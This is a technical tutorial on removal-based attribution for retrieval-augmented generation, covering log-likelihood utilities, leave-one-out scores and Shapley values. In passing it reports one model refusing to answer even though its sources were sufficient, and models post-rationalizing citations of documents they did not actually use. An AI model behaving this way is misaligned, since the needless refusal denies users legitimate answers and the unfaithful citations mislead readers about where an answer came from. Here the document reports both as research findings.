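# Utility-based attribution for retrieval-augmented generation: scoring which retrieved documents shaped a language model's answer

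## What document attribution measures

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component called the retriever picks documents that look relevant to a question, and a language model answers the question with those documents in its prompt. Developers use RAG because a model on its own has gaps in its knowledge, holds outdated facts and sometimes makes things up, and the documents can supply the information it lacks. Document attribution is the attempt to work out which of those documents shaped the answer. Utility-based attribution removes documents from the prompt and measures how much less likely the model then is to give the same answer.

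The parts are easiest to see in a toy case. Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, invented a country called Suvsambil for some of their test questions. In a slightly adapted version of one of them, a user asks what the weather is in Suvsambil, and the retriever returns three documents:

1. Suvsambil has sunny weather today.
2. Mountains cover most of Suvsambil.
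3. Tentak is under cloud.

When the model answers, "The weather in Suvsambil is sunny," we can trace the answer to the first document without an attribution method. The country does not exist, so the model cannot have learned about its weather in training, and only the first document mentions it. Sources are harder to identify for ordinary questions, because the documents are long, several of them bear on the answer, and the model may have learned the answer in training. A document's presence in the prompt also doesn't guarantee that the model used it, as *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) points out about RAG in general.

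### Tokens and log-probability

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given everything so far: the documents, the question and whatever part of the answer already exists. The system picks a token, appends it, and the model goes again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens,

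$$P(R \mid Q, D) = \prod_{t} P(r_t \mid Q, D, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1}),$$

where $Q$ is the question, $D$ the set of documents, $R$ the answer and $r_t$ its $t$-th token.

Products of many numbers below one shrink quickly. If each of fifty tokens has probability 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.005, although each token was likely. Researchers therefore usually work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum (here 50 × ln 0.9, or about −5.3). A log-probability is never above zero, and values closer to zero mean more likely text. Differences between log-probabilities correspond to ratios between probabilities, so a drop of 0.69 makes the text half as likely and a drop of 2.3 makes it a tenth as likely.

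One can compute this number by feeding the model the prompt followed by a fixed text and reading off the probability it gives to each token of that text in turn, a procedure known as teacher forcing. The model does not have to generate a new answer, so the same text can be scored under many different prompts, as attribution by removal requires.

### Taking documents away

The target answer is the answer the model gave with all the retrieved documents in the prompt. The scores are meant to explain this answer, whether it is right or wrong. An ablation is another run of the model with some documents removed from the prompt, leaving a subset $S$ of $D$. The run either scores the target answer or generates a new one. Each document has a document score, a number that measures how much the target answer depended on it.

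Suppose that the target answer about Suvsambil has a probability of 0.80 with all three documents, 0.02 without the first and 0.78 without the second (the figures are made up). Removing the first document lowers the answer's log probability by 3.69, and removing the second lowers it by 0.03. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), which scores parts of a prompt in a similar way, counts a part as relevant if removing it changes the probability of the response by a factor of at least two. By that standard, only the first of these two documents is relevant. A document's score can also be negative, if removing it makes the answer more likely.

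The simplest scheme removes one document at a time. Others remove documents in groups and combine the results; the best known of these is the Shapley value. A number that rates how well a subset of the documents does is called a utility, and the most common choice is log-probability.

Ablating part of the context can change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who delete the text rather than replace it with a placeholder, illustrate the risk with three sentences: John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, he sometimes visits San Francisco. Without the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John. This problem is less likely with whole documents than with single sentences, because a pronoun in one article rarely refers to someone named in another, but it could still occur when documents continue or comment on each other.

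Attribution can also target a single statement in the answer, by measuring its probability given the documents and the answer up to that point. Users often want this, but it can miss a document's indirect influence, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues also describe. For example, a model might write "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." from a document that gives the year of birth. The first sentence is attributed to the document, but the second may not be attributed to any document, because the first sentence stays in place during the ablation and already contains the birth year the model needs to calculate the age.

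### Influence and support

"Attribution" has two meanings in this literature, which Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) named in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. Corroborative attribution looks for sources that support a statement. A common test is whether a reader would accept the sentence "According to this source, …" with the statement filled in. Contributive attribution looks for sources that caused the model to produce the statement. Worledge and colleagues mainly had training data in mind for contributive attribution, but ContextCite applied it to the text in the prompt. The removal-based scores for RAG documents are also contributive.

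Influence and support differ most visibly when a model misreads a source. A blog post by the ContextCite team, *Using ContextCite for LLM reliability*, gives a real case. The team gave Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, Wikipedia's article on cacti and asked whether one can over-water a cactus. Part of the answer advised letting the soil dry out between thorough waterings, especially in winter. The article gives that advice for the growing season, which the model had apparently confused with the dormant winter season. A person who checks the advice for support will find no passage that backs it, and may well conclude that the model made it up. The influence scores led to the passages the model had misread, so a reader can see what went wrong and correct the statement.

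The same answer warned that over-watering leads to root rot. ContextCite found nothing in the article that led the model to make this claim, and the model gave the same warning when asked again without the article. The claim may well be true, but it did not come from the article, so the article is no reason to trust it until someone has checked whether the article supports it.

The right kind of attribution depends on the task. A reader checking whether a statement is true should look for support rather than a high influence score, since a false document can be very influential. A support check is little help to a developer who needs to know why a system produced a false statement because, as Worledge and colleagues observe, verifying a fact against outside sources does little to explain why the model stated it.

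### Citations written by the model

Many RAG systems have the model write its own citations, typically a bracketed number after each sentence. The model generates these citations just as it generates the rest of its answer, so they don't necessarily show which documents it used.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. In their example, a model is asked for the capital of Germany, and one retrieved document reads "The capital of Germany is Berlin." The model may take its answer from that document and cite it. Or it may answer from its training and then cite the document because it agrees, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The answer and citation are the same in both cases, so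 a reader can't tell from the output which one happened.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested a model's citations by changing a passage in its prompt. They gave the model five passages and asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited the passage about him. They then copied four words of that answer onto the end of another passage, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon passage, even though the passage about Ledger was still there. On questions based on Wikipedia, the citation moved in this way for roughly one cited sentence in seven.

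van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, went inside a model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to find out what triggers a citation. They ran each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant document of the same form, and copied internal activations from one run into the other to see which of them switched the citation on or off. Much turned on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The model's internal state at the answer itself was not one of the most decisive factors. van Dort and Heuss conclude that a shallow matching rule, running alongside the generation of the answer, can produce the citation. They located the mechanism in one small model on short single-fact questions, so other models may well cite by a different route, but even one such mechanism is enough to make a citation poor evidence of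 where an answer came from.

Removal-based scores compare the probability of an answer with and without a document, so they do not rely on the model's own account of how it answered. In the German example, if "Berlin" is already very likely without the first document, adding the document barely changes the probability. The document then gets a low score even though it plainly supports the answer, because the score measures influence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues list this among the behaviours of ContextCite that users may find unintuitive.

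### Other methods and the access they need

Attention-based methods estimate influence from a model's attention weights, which govern how much each earlier token feeds into the next one. The model computes these weights anyway when it generates the answer, so using them takes almost no extra computation, but reading them requires access to the model's internals. They also do not directly measure causal influence, as *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) points out. In the ContextCite experiments, attention averaged over all parts of the model came close to the removal-based scores on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) got much better results by using ablations to learn how much to rely on each attention head, one of the separate units that compute the weights. Gradient-based methods calculate how much the log-probability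 of the answer changes with small changes in the input tokens, which requires the model's parameters and much more memory and computation. Removal-based methods need only a model that accepts an altered prompt and returns the probability of a given text.

Many commercial services do not meet even this smaller requirement. Some closed models return log-probabilities for the tokens they generate but not for a target text that the user supplies, according to *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026). The hosted models in *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines when an open model can stand in for a closed one, returned log-probabilities only for the few most likely tokens, whereas a model run locally gives exact values for any token. For services that return only text, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language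 Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, train a separate model on the closed model's prompts and responses and use it to estimate influence. These estimates are less direct than an ablation of the closed model because they come from the separate model.

### Where the approach came from

The idea of scoring a part by what happens without it is much older than language models. In 1953, the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed dividing what players earn together by crediting each player with what that player adds, on average, to groups of the others. Machine learning researchers later applied similar scoring to models. LIME in 2016 and Kernel SHAP in 2017 scored the input features behind a single prediction, and from 2019 on, Data Shapley, datamodels and related methods scored training examples. Leaving out a training example requires, in principle, training the model again, while leaving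 out part of a prompt requires only one more run. That takes far less compute, though many runs of a large language model still take a lot.

ContextCite applied this line of work to the prompt in 2024, mostly scoring single sentences. Nematov and colleagues moved to whole retrieved documents in July 2025. Methods for scoring individual tokens already existed, but Nematov and colleagues argue that adding up those scores over a document is not trivial and that such methods still need access to the model's internals. With ten documents per question, they could compute exact Shapley values on open models, and they compared five methods that need less computation, including ContextCite, against those values.

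## Choosing what counts as a good answer: the utility function

Every removal-based score is a difference between utilities, so a developer first has to decide what number v(S) to record for a subset S of the documents. Different choices can rank the same documents differently. Some choices measure which documents led the model to its answer, while others measure which documents help it answer correctly, and these measurements differ whenever the answer is wrong.

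### The log-likelihood of the target answer

Nematov and colleagues write the usual utility, the log-probability or log-likelihood of the target answer, as a sum over the answer's tokens:

$$v(S) = \sum_{t=1}^{|R|} \log P(r_t \mid r_1, \dots, r_{t-1}, Q, S).$$

Suppose that the model's answer about Suvsambil had been "It is sunny." and that this makes four tokens. The probabilities below are invented.

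| Token to score | Answer text already in place | Probability with all documents | Probability without the first document |
|---|---|---|---|
| It | none | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| is | It | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| sunny | It is | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| . | It is sunny | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The whole answer has a probability of 0.754 with all documents and 0.028 without the first. The logarithms are −0.28 and −3.58, so removing the first document lowers the log-probability by 3.30. The token "sunny" accounts for 2.89 of this drop. The other 0.41 comes from "It", perhaps because a model without the document would be more likely to begin with "I don't know."

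The last row shows the effect of teacher forcing. Without the document, the model would be very unlikely to write "sunny", but the procedure inserts the word anyway, so the full stop after it is as likely as before. In a longer answer, if a name appears in only one document, removing that document causes a large drop in the name's probability at its first mention and usually a much smaller one at its second, because by then the name is already in the text. Teacher forcing also saves time, because the model can score all the tokens of a known answer in one pass.

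Log-likelihood's main weakness is that it depends on exact wording. Suppose another document reads "The sun is shining in Suvsambil today." Without the first document, the model can still answer correctly, but it may now word the answer as "The sun is shining." The target answer becomes less likely even though the information is still in the prompt, so part of the first document's score reflects its phrasing. A developer can check for this by generating a new answer from the reduced prompt and reading it.

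Length is a second problem. Each extra token adds another negative term, and small changes add up. If each of a hundred tokens becomes 0.7% less likely, the whole answer becomes about half as likely. This matters little within one answer, because every subset is scored on the same tokens. But a fixed threshold, such as "a factor of two", means different things for answers of different lengths.

Dividing the answer's log-probability by its number of tokens corrects for length. Perplexity, a common measure of this kind, is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) uses it to trace a chain of reasoning backwards. The method masks sentences in the context and in the model's own reasoning, and finds the reasoning sentence whose removal raises the answer's perplexity most. It then looks for whatever that sentence depended on, and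 continues until it reaches the context. However, averaging dilutes a change concentrated in one token. In a hundred-token answer, the drop of 2.89 at "sunny" shrinks to 0.029 per token.

### Log-odds and single statements

Cohen-Wang and colleagues start from the same probability but rescale it. Their method fits a linear model to the utilities of sampled subsets, and a linear model can predict any number, whereas a probability has to lie between 0 and 1. They therefore use the log-odds of the answer, also called its logit,

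$$\log \frac{p}{1-p},$$

which can take any value. For unlikely answers this is almost the same as the log-probability: at $p = 0.028$ the two are −3.55 and −3.58. They differ when the answer is nearly certain. A rise from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only 0.009 to the log-probability but 2.3 to the log-odds. The choice therefore matters mostly for short answers, since a long answer rarely has a total probability near one. It can't change the ranking when a developer removes one document at a time, because both measures rise with $p$. It can change the ranking in schemes that average over many subsets, such as the Shapley value.

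To score one statement, the developer adds up the log-probabilities of only that statement's tokens. Teacher forcing has already produced a log-probability for every token, so the developer can reuse the same ablations for every statement in the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that once these runs are done, scoring each further statement takes very little compute. In their experiments, they split every response into sentences and scored each one separately.

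The span can be as short as one token. For "sunny" alone, the drop is 2.89, and the choice of "It" as an opening word no longer affects the result. Narrowing the span removes much of the noise from wording and also helps when the model could already produce part of the answer without the retrieved documents.

### Scoring the correct answer instead

Suppose the model had confused Suvsambil with Tentak and answered "It is cloudy." The document about Tentak gets a high score if that answer is the target, which is right if the aim is to explain the mistake. It gets a negative score if the target is "It is sunny.", because removing the document makes this correct answer more likely.

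Xu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Utility-based Retriever Through Shared Context Attribution for Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, needed scores of this second kind to teach a retriever which passages help. They remove passages at random and add up the logits of the tokens in the reference answer, the one the dataset lists as correct. "Logit" here normally means the raw score a model gives a token before it converts all the scores into probabilities, rather than log-odds. Adding the same constant to every raw score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so sums of raw logits are harder to compare between prompts than log-probabilities are. The scores still worked well in a preliminary test with ten passages per question, reaching about 80% or more on all three datasets in nDCG, a ranking measure on which a perfect order gets 100%.

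Scoring a reference answer requires the same access to the model as scoring the model's own answer, plus a known correct answer, which is usually unavailable outside benchmarks.

### Regenerating the answer and grading it

A developer who gets only text back from a model can't compute any of these numbers, but can have the model write a new answer from each subset and then rate that answer. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which a grader model scores the answer between 0 and 1 and the developer subtracts the score of the answer written without any documents. The result measures how good an answer the subset allows, whatever its wording.

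Graders are sensitive to wording too, although in principle using one solves the wording problem. Two of the answers that Patel and colleagues examined stated that Connie May Fowler was a memoirist and named the same two memoirs as evidence. One said that the source "explicitly states that she wrote memoirs", the other that it describes her as a "memoirist". The first received a mean score of 0.3 and the second 1.0. The scores did not vary over ten runs, so averaging repeated runs would not have helped.

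An error of this size can ruin an attribution. The model wrote the first answer from four relevant sources and the second from the same four plus an irrelevant one. Going by the grades, the irrelevant source improved the answer by 0.7 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

Patel and colleagues found that irrelevant sources often received tiny scores above zero, which made the order at the bottom of the ranking unstable, so for most methods they set scores below 0.05 to zero. Their prompts also told the model not to fill gaps in the sources from its own knowledge, and Claude Sonnet 4 followed this instruction so strictly that it refused to answer even when the sources were sufficient. A grader would probably give such a refusal a low score, which would wrongly suggest that the sources lacked evidence. Their own method scores each document once against the key points of the original answer. This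 avoids grading whole answers repeatedly and brings the method closer to measuring support than influence.

A fixed formula can replace the grader. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) uses the term "scalarizer" for a function that turns output text into a number. Some scalarizers that work from text alone gave explanations close to those based on log-probabilities, so they may be useful for closed models that don't expose log-probabilities.

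However, Nematov and colleagues conclude that cosine similarity can be a misleading guide to factual accuracy. It measures how close two texts are after an embedding model has turned each into a list of numbers. They used it to compare their models' answers with reference answers. Similarity was 0.87 to 0.88 on BioASQ, a biomedical dataset whose reference answers are mostly full sentences, but only 0.38 to 0.42 on Natural Questions, where the reference is often a word or two. When a model judged whether the answers were correct, its results conflicted with the similarity scores. Comparing a new answer with the target answer should reduce the mismatch in length, since the same model wrote both. But answers that disagree, such as "It is sunny" and "It is cloudy", may still score as similar.

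### Task accuracy

Another option is to count correct answers. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, prefer this because, in their view, likelihood shows only how confident a model is in certain tokens, while accuracy shows whether it can apply the knowledge. They measure accuracy over a set of questions under four conditions: no context, the full context, only the k highest-scoring segments, and everything except those segments. Two ratios follow:

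$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{A_{\text{top only}} - A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{none}}}, \qquad \text{share lost} = \frac{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{top removed}}}{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{none}}}.$$

Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly without context, 80% with the full context, 70% with only the top segments, and 60% with the full context minus those segments. The top segments alone then recover 0.75 of the gain from adding context, and removing them loses 0.5 of it.

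The two ratios can differ widely. On Llama-3-8B, the top segment chosen by the TokenShapley method recovered 0.46 of the gain, but removing that segment lost only 0.06. Trinh and colleagues explain that this happens when the remaining segments can supply the same information.

Accuracy needs only text and a list of correct answers, but it is too coarse for explaining one answer. A single answer is either right or wrong, so most removals don't change the score, even when they make the model much less certain. The ratios also become unstable when the context barely improves accuracy, because the denominator is close to zero. Accuracy is better suited to comparing attribution methods over many questions.

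### Distances between predictions

Log-likelihood uses only one of the many probabilities that a model computes at each step. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, use all of them. Their method, ARC-JSD, removes one sentence at a time and compares the model's predictions with and without it at each token of the target answer. The measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

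$$\mathrm{JSD}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_w p(w) \log_2 \frac{p(w)}{m(w)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_w q(w) \log_2 \frac{q(w)}{m(w)}, \qquad m = \frac{p+q}{2},$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the two sets of predictions and $w$ runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is 0 bits when the predictions are identical and 1 bit when they have no token in common. If "sunny", "cloudy" and "unknown" have probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 with a sentence and 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90 without it, the divergence is 0.67 bits. A sentence's score is the sum of these values over the answer.

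Li and colleagues considered several alternatives to the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, from which it derives, grows without limit as the probability of a previously likely token approaches zero. Total variation, which adds up the differences in probability, has a limit but treats all shifts alike. It gives the same value when 5% of the probability moves among unlikely tokens as when the top token loses 5%, although only the second shift could change the answer. The Wasserstein distance requires a measure of how far apart two tokens are, and no standard one exists for a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is at most one bit per token, but its total still grows with the length of the answer.

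The method often picks out sensible words. In the answer "A mosquito has two wings", for example, the token "two" contributed most to the score. In tests on four small models, the method's top-scoring sentence matched the dataset's labelled evidence more often than those of ContextCite and two other methods, by about 10.7% on average. Those labels mark the sentences that support the correct answer, so the result is only indirect evidence that the method finds the sentences that influenced the model.

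A divergence measures how much the predictions change, not whether the answer became more or less likely, so a sentence that made the answer less likely gets a positive score, just as a helpful one does. To tell them apart, a developer has to check whether removing the sentence raised or lowered the answer's log-probability. The method also needs the model's probabilities for every possible token, so a service that returns them for only the few most likely tokens isn't enough.

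Li and colleagues suggest that if every sentence scores below 0.02 bits, roughly the level of noise, the system should report that it used no evidence passage. They take uniformly low scores to mean that the model answered from memory or that the passages were irrelevant. Scores could also be low because two sentences state the same fact, so that removing either one changes little.

### What to remove and how

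The unit of removal should match what the scores are for. Someone deciding which publisher to pay needs scores for whole documents, while someone checking a claim needs scores for sentences. Smaller units mean more pieces to test. In the Natural Questions examples that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used, the context averaged 103 sentences. They also tried single words as units, on a reading-comprehension dataset called DROP, and the scores predicted the effects of removal less well. They suggest that an answer may depend on many words at once, and that words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do.

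Averaging sentence scores is a poor way to score documents. Patel and colleagues tried removing one sentence at a time and averaging the drops in utility within each document. The top-ranked documents had an overlap of 0.26 with those that human annotators had marked as relevant (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.52 when whole documents were removed. One likely reason for the lower overlap is that averaging dilutes the effect of a single decisive sentence in a long document. The sentence method also used more than three times as many tokens.

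The simplest way to remove text is to delete it and join what is left, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues do. In a dataset of short titled documents, they kept each title as long as at least one of the document's sentences remained. A title can give away part of an answer, so a developer who scores whole documents should delete the title along with the text.

Deletion also shortens the prompt and shifts all the text after the deleted document. Replacing the document with a placeholder such as "document removed" preserves the number of documents, but the model may react to the placeholder. *Tokengeist* (2026) leaves the text in place and sets its attention mask to zero, which stops the model from attending to those tokens and keeps the target answer at the same token positions in every run. This requires control over the attention mask, which most hosted services don't offer.

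The remaining documents should normally stay in their original order, because the model produced the target answer with that order and reordering them can itself change the scores. Patel and colleagues instead shuffle the sources before every call so that no source benefits from its place in the prompt. Shuffling makes sense for dividing money among publishers, since it would be unfair for position to affect their pay, but a fixed order is better for explaining one particular answer because it is closer to the prompt the model saw.

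### The value of having no documents

The utility of the empty set, $v(\varnothing)$, is the score of the answer when the model sees only the question. Many methods subtract it from every utility so that the empty set has utility zero. This doesn't change any document's marginal contribution, because the constant cancels when one utility is subtracted from another.

The number is still worth recording, since $v(D) - v(\varnothing)$ measures the documents' combined effect. *LLM Microscope* (2025) uses the same difference, computed for the correct answer, to measure whether a context helps or harms. If $v(D)$ is −0.28 and $v(\varnothing)$ is −4.10, the documents raised the log-probability by 3.82. If $v(\varnothing)$ is instead −0.35, they raised it by only 0.07, and a detailed ranking of them would mean little.

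If the prompt for the empty set still instructs the model to answer only from the documents provided, the model may decline to answer, which makes the target answer unlikely even if the model knows it. Removing the instruction from that prompt solves this problem, but then the prompts with and without documents also differ in their instructions. Whichever version the developer chooses, the instructions should stay the same for every subset.

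| Utility | Question it answers | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood or log-odds of the model's own answer | Which documents led the model to give this answer? | Probabilities for a text the developer supplies |
| Log-likelihood of one statement | Which documents led to this part of the answer? | The same |
| Log-likelihood of a reference answer | Which documents make the correct answer more likely? | The same, plus a correct answer |
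| Grade of a regenerated answer | Which documents allow a good answer, in any wording? | Text only, plus a grader model |
| Similarity of a regenerated answer to the target | Which documents keep the answer roughly the same? | Text only |
| Task accuracy | Do the selected documents let the model answer correctly over many questions? | Text only, plus correct answers |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | Which documents change the model's predictions, in either direction? | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every token |

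## Computing exact scores for a small set of documents

After choosing a utility, a developer turns the utilities of different subsets into one score per document. With only a few documents, the developer can measure the utility v(S) of every subset S and compute the scores exactly. Leave-one-out and the Shapley value are two standard scoring methods, and they can give very different scores when documents repeat each other.

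### Leave-one-out

Take the question about the weather in Suvsambil again, but replace the document about Tentak with a second weather report. Nematov and colleagues wrote test questions of this kind. The documents are now:

1. Suvsambil has sunny weather today.
2. Mountains cover most of Suvsambil.
3. The sun is shining in Suvsambil.

Suppose that the target answer is a few sentences long and that its log-probability takes these invented values:

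| Documents in the prompt | v |
|---|---|
| None | −40 |
| 2 | −40 |
| 1, or 1 and 2 | −2 |
| 3, or 2 and 3 | −4 |
| 1 and 3, or all three | −1 |

Either weather report is enough for the model to give the answer. Document 1 scores slightly higher on its own, perhaps because the answer uses its wording. Document 2 makes no difference in any combination.

The leave-one-out score is the drop in utility when one document goes and all the others stay:

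$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = v(D) - v(D \setminus \{i\}).$$

Document 1 scores −1 − (−4) = 3, document 2 scores −1 − (−1) = 0, and document 3 scores −1 − (−2) = 1. These scores are easy to interpret because each measures the effect of a removal the developer tried. Removing document 1 makes the answer about 20 times less likely, and removing document 3 makes it about 2.7 times less likely.

The scores add up to only 4, although the three documents together raised the log-probability by 39. Most of the gain is missing because removing one weather report still leaves the other in the prompt. If every document had an exact copy in the prompt, all the scores would be zero. Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026) show this for the training data of a simple classifier in *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*. Only three training points had nonzero leave-one-out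 values, and once every point had a duplicate, all the values were zero.

### The Shapley value

To compute a Shapley value, imagine adding the documents to an empty prompt one at a time, in random order. Each document gets credit for the change in utility at the moment it arrives, and its Shapley value is the average of this credit over all possible orders. Three documents can arrive in six orders:

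| Order of arrival | Credit to document 1 | Credit to document 2 | Credit to document 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 38 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 38 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 38 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 3 | 0 | 36 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 3 | 0 | 36 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 0 | 36 |
| Average | 20.5 | 0 | 18.5 |

The order of arrival is only a way to compute the average and is unrelated to the order of the documents in the prompt. Documents 1 and 3 have a joint utility of −1 whichever arrives first.

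As a formula, with $n$ documents and $P_i^{\pi}$ for the set of documents that come before document $i$ in the order $\pi$, the Shapley value is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \left[ v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi}) \right].$$

Many orders repeat the same comparison. In both 2, 3, 1 and 3, 2, 1, for example, document 1 joins documents 2 and 3. Grouping the orders by the set $S$ of documents already present gives the version that most papers print:

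$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the documents in $S$ come before document $i$. Those documents can arrive in $|S|!$ different orders, the documents after $i$ can arrive in $(n - |S| - 1)!$ orders, and there are $n!$ orders in total. With three documents, the weight is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each single document and 1/3 for the pair. For document 1 this gives

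$$\phi_1 = \frac{1}{3}(38) + \frac{1}{6}(38) + \frac{1}{6}(3) + \frac{1}{3}(3) = 20.5.$$

A document is equally likely to arrive in any position, so each size of $S$ gets a total weight of $1/n$, split equally among all subsets of that size. With ten documents, the empty set is the only set of its size and has a weight of 1/10, while each of the 126 possible sets of four other documents has a weight of 1/1,260. The leave-one-out score is the document's contribution when $S$ contains all nine other documents, so it also has a weight of 1/10 in the average.

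### Why the two scores disagree

On its own, document 1 raises the utility by 38, and document 3 raises it by 36. Together they raise it by 39, which is 35 less than the sum of their separate effects (74), so either document could have supplied 35 of the 39.

Leave-one-out subtracts the whole overlap from both documents, which leaves 38 − 35 = 3 and 36 − 35 = 1. The Shapley value subtracts half of it from each, which leaves 38 − 17.5 = 20.5 and 36 − 17.5 = 18.5. Both calculations are correct, but leave-one-out scores measure the effect of removing one document from this prompt, while Shapley values divide the total effect of including the documents among them.

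A large Shapley value and a small leave-one-out score for the same document suggest that other documents could have supplied much of what it contributed. A developer who has measured the utility of every subset can compute both scores without running the model again.

### The four axioms

Lloyd Shapley arrived at the formula by listing conditions, or axioms, that a fair division should meet, and proving that only one rule meets them all. Patel and colleagues state four of them for retrieved sources:

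- Efficiency: the scores add up to the utility of all the documents together, with the empty set at zero.
- Symmetry: two documents get the same score if they add the same amount to every subset that contains neither of them.
- Null player: a document that never changes the utility gets zero.
- Additivity: if one utility is the sum of two others, each document's score is the sum of its scores under those two.

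A log-likelihood is not zero for the empty set, so the efficiency axiom needs a small adjustment. The scores must add up to the gain, $v(D) - v(\varnothing)$, rather than to $v(D)$. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) defines the axiom this way. In the example, the scores add up to −1 − (−40) = 39. This always holds because, in every row of the table of orders, the utility goes from $v(\varnothing)$ to $v(D)$, and each change along the way is credited to exactly one document.

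The example also shows why only one rule satisfies the axioms. Its utility, measured from the empty prompt, is the sum of three simpler ones: 38 whenever document 1 is present, 36 whenever document 3 is present, and −35 whenever both are. In the first, documents 2 and 3 are null players, so document 1 must get all 38. Document 3 must get all 36 in the second for the same reason. In the third, documents 1 and 3 are interchangeable, so each must get −17.5. Additivity then requires 20.5 for document 1 and 18.5 for document 3. Every utility is a sum of this kind, with one term for each non-empty group of documents, so the axioms determine the scores in every case.

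### What additivity means

Nematov and colleagues write that these axioms generally fail in RAG because the log-likelihood is "non-additive". They take additivity to mean that two separate groups of documents have a joint utility equal to the sum of their utilities,

$$v(S_1 \cup S_2) = v(S_1) + v(S_2).$$

The log-likelihood does break this condition, as the overlap of 35 shows. But Shapley's axiom is a different condition. Sobolev, in *Shapley value*, gives it as

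$$\phi_i(v + u) = \phi_i(v) + \phi_i(u),$$

where $v$ and $u$ are two utilities defined on the same documents. The axiom restricts the scoring rule and places no restriction on $v$. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Shapley's theorem needs only a finite set of players and a number for each subset, with zero for the empty set. Any log-likelihood satisfies this after the developer subtracts $v(\varnothing)$, so the Shapley values of a log-likelihood meet all four axioms.

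The Shapley value is useful because a document's contribution depends on which other documents are present, and it averages that contribution over subsets of them. If utility were a sum over documents, each document would add the same amount to every subset, and leave-one-out would give the same scores with far fewer runs.

Additivity in Shapley's sense is convenient for log-likelihoods, because the log-likelihood of an answer is a sum over its tokens. Suppose that the answer about Suvsambil has two sentences, with these invented log-probabilities:

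| | No weather report | Document 1 only | Document 3 only | Both | Shapley value of document 1 | Shapley value of document 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence | −30 | −1 | −3 | −0.5 | 15.75 | 13.75 |
| Second sentence | −10 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| Whole answer | −40 | −2 | −4 | −1 | 20.5 | 18.5 |

The scores for the sentences add up to the scores for the answer, so a developer can compute them sentence by sentence, or token by token, and combine them later. Patel and colleagues use this property to score each key point of an answer separately and then add up the results.

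The mistake does not affect the Shapley scores Nematov and colleagues report, because they compute them with the standard formula. But it weakens their suggestion that methods which fit a linear model to the utilities, such as Kernel SHAP, perform well because a linear model upholds the additivity axiom. A linear model is a sum over documents, which the axiom does not require.

Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026) use "additive" in yet another sense in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*. They call a method additive if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output, which is close to the efficiency property in the list above.

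Additivity is also the hardest of the four axioms to defend as a matter of fairness. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, considers it mainly a mathematical convenience, but points to a 1985 theorem by Young that avoids it. Young kept efficiency and symmetry and replaced the other two axioms with marginality, which requires a player to receive the same amount in any two games where that player's marginal contributions are the same. The Shapley value is again the only rule that satisfies all three conditions, so a developer who doubts additivity can still accept the formula.

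### What the axioms do not guarantee

The axioms guarantee a consistent division of the gain, but that division may not be the explanation a user wants. Someone who sees scores of 20.5 and 18.5 might conclude that the answer needed both weather reports, when either was enough. Two documents that helped only in combination would also get equal scores. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) argues more broadly that the mathematical properties of Shapley values do not make them a natural fit for what people want from explanations.

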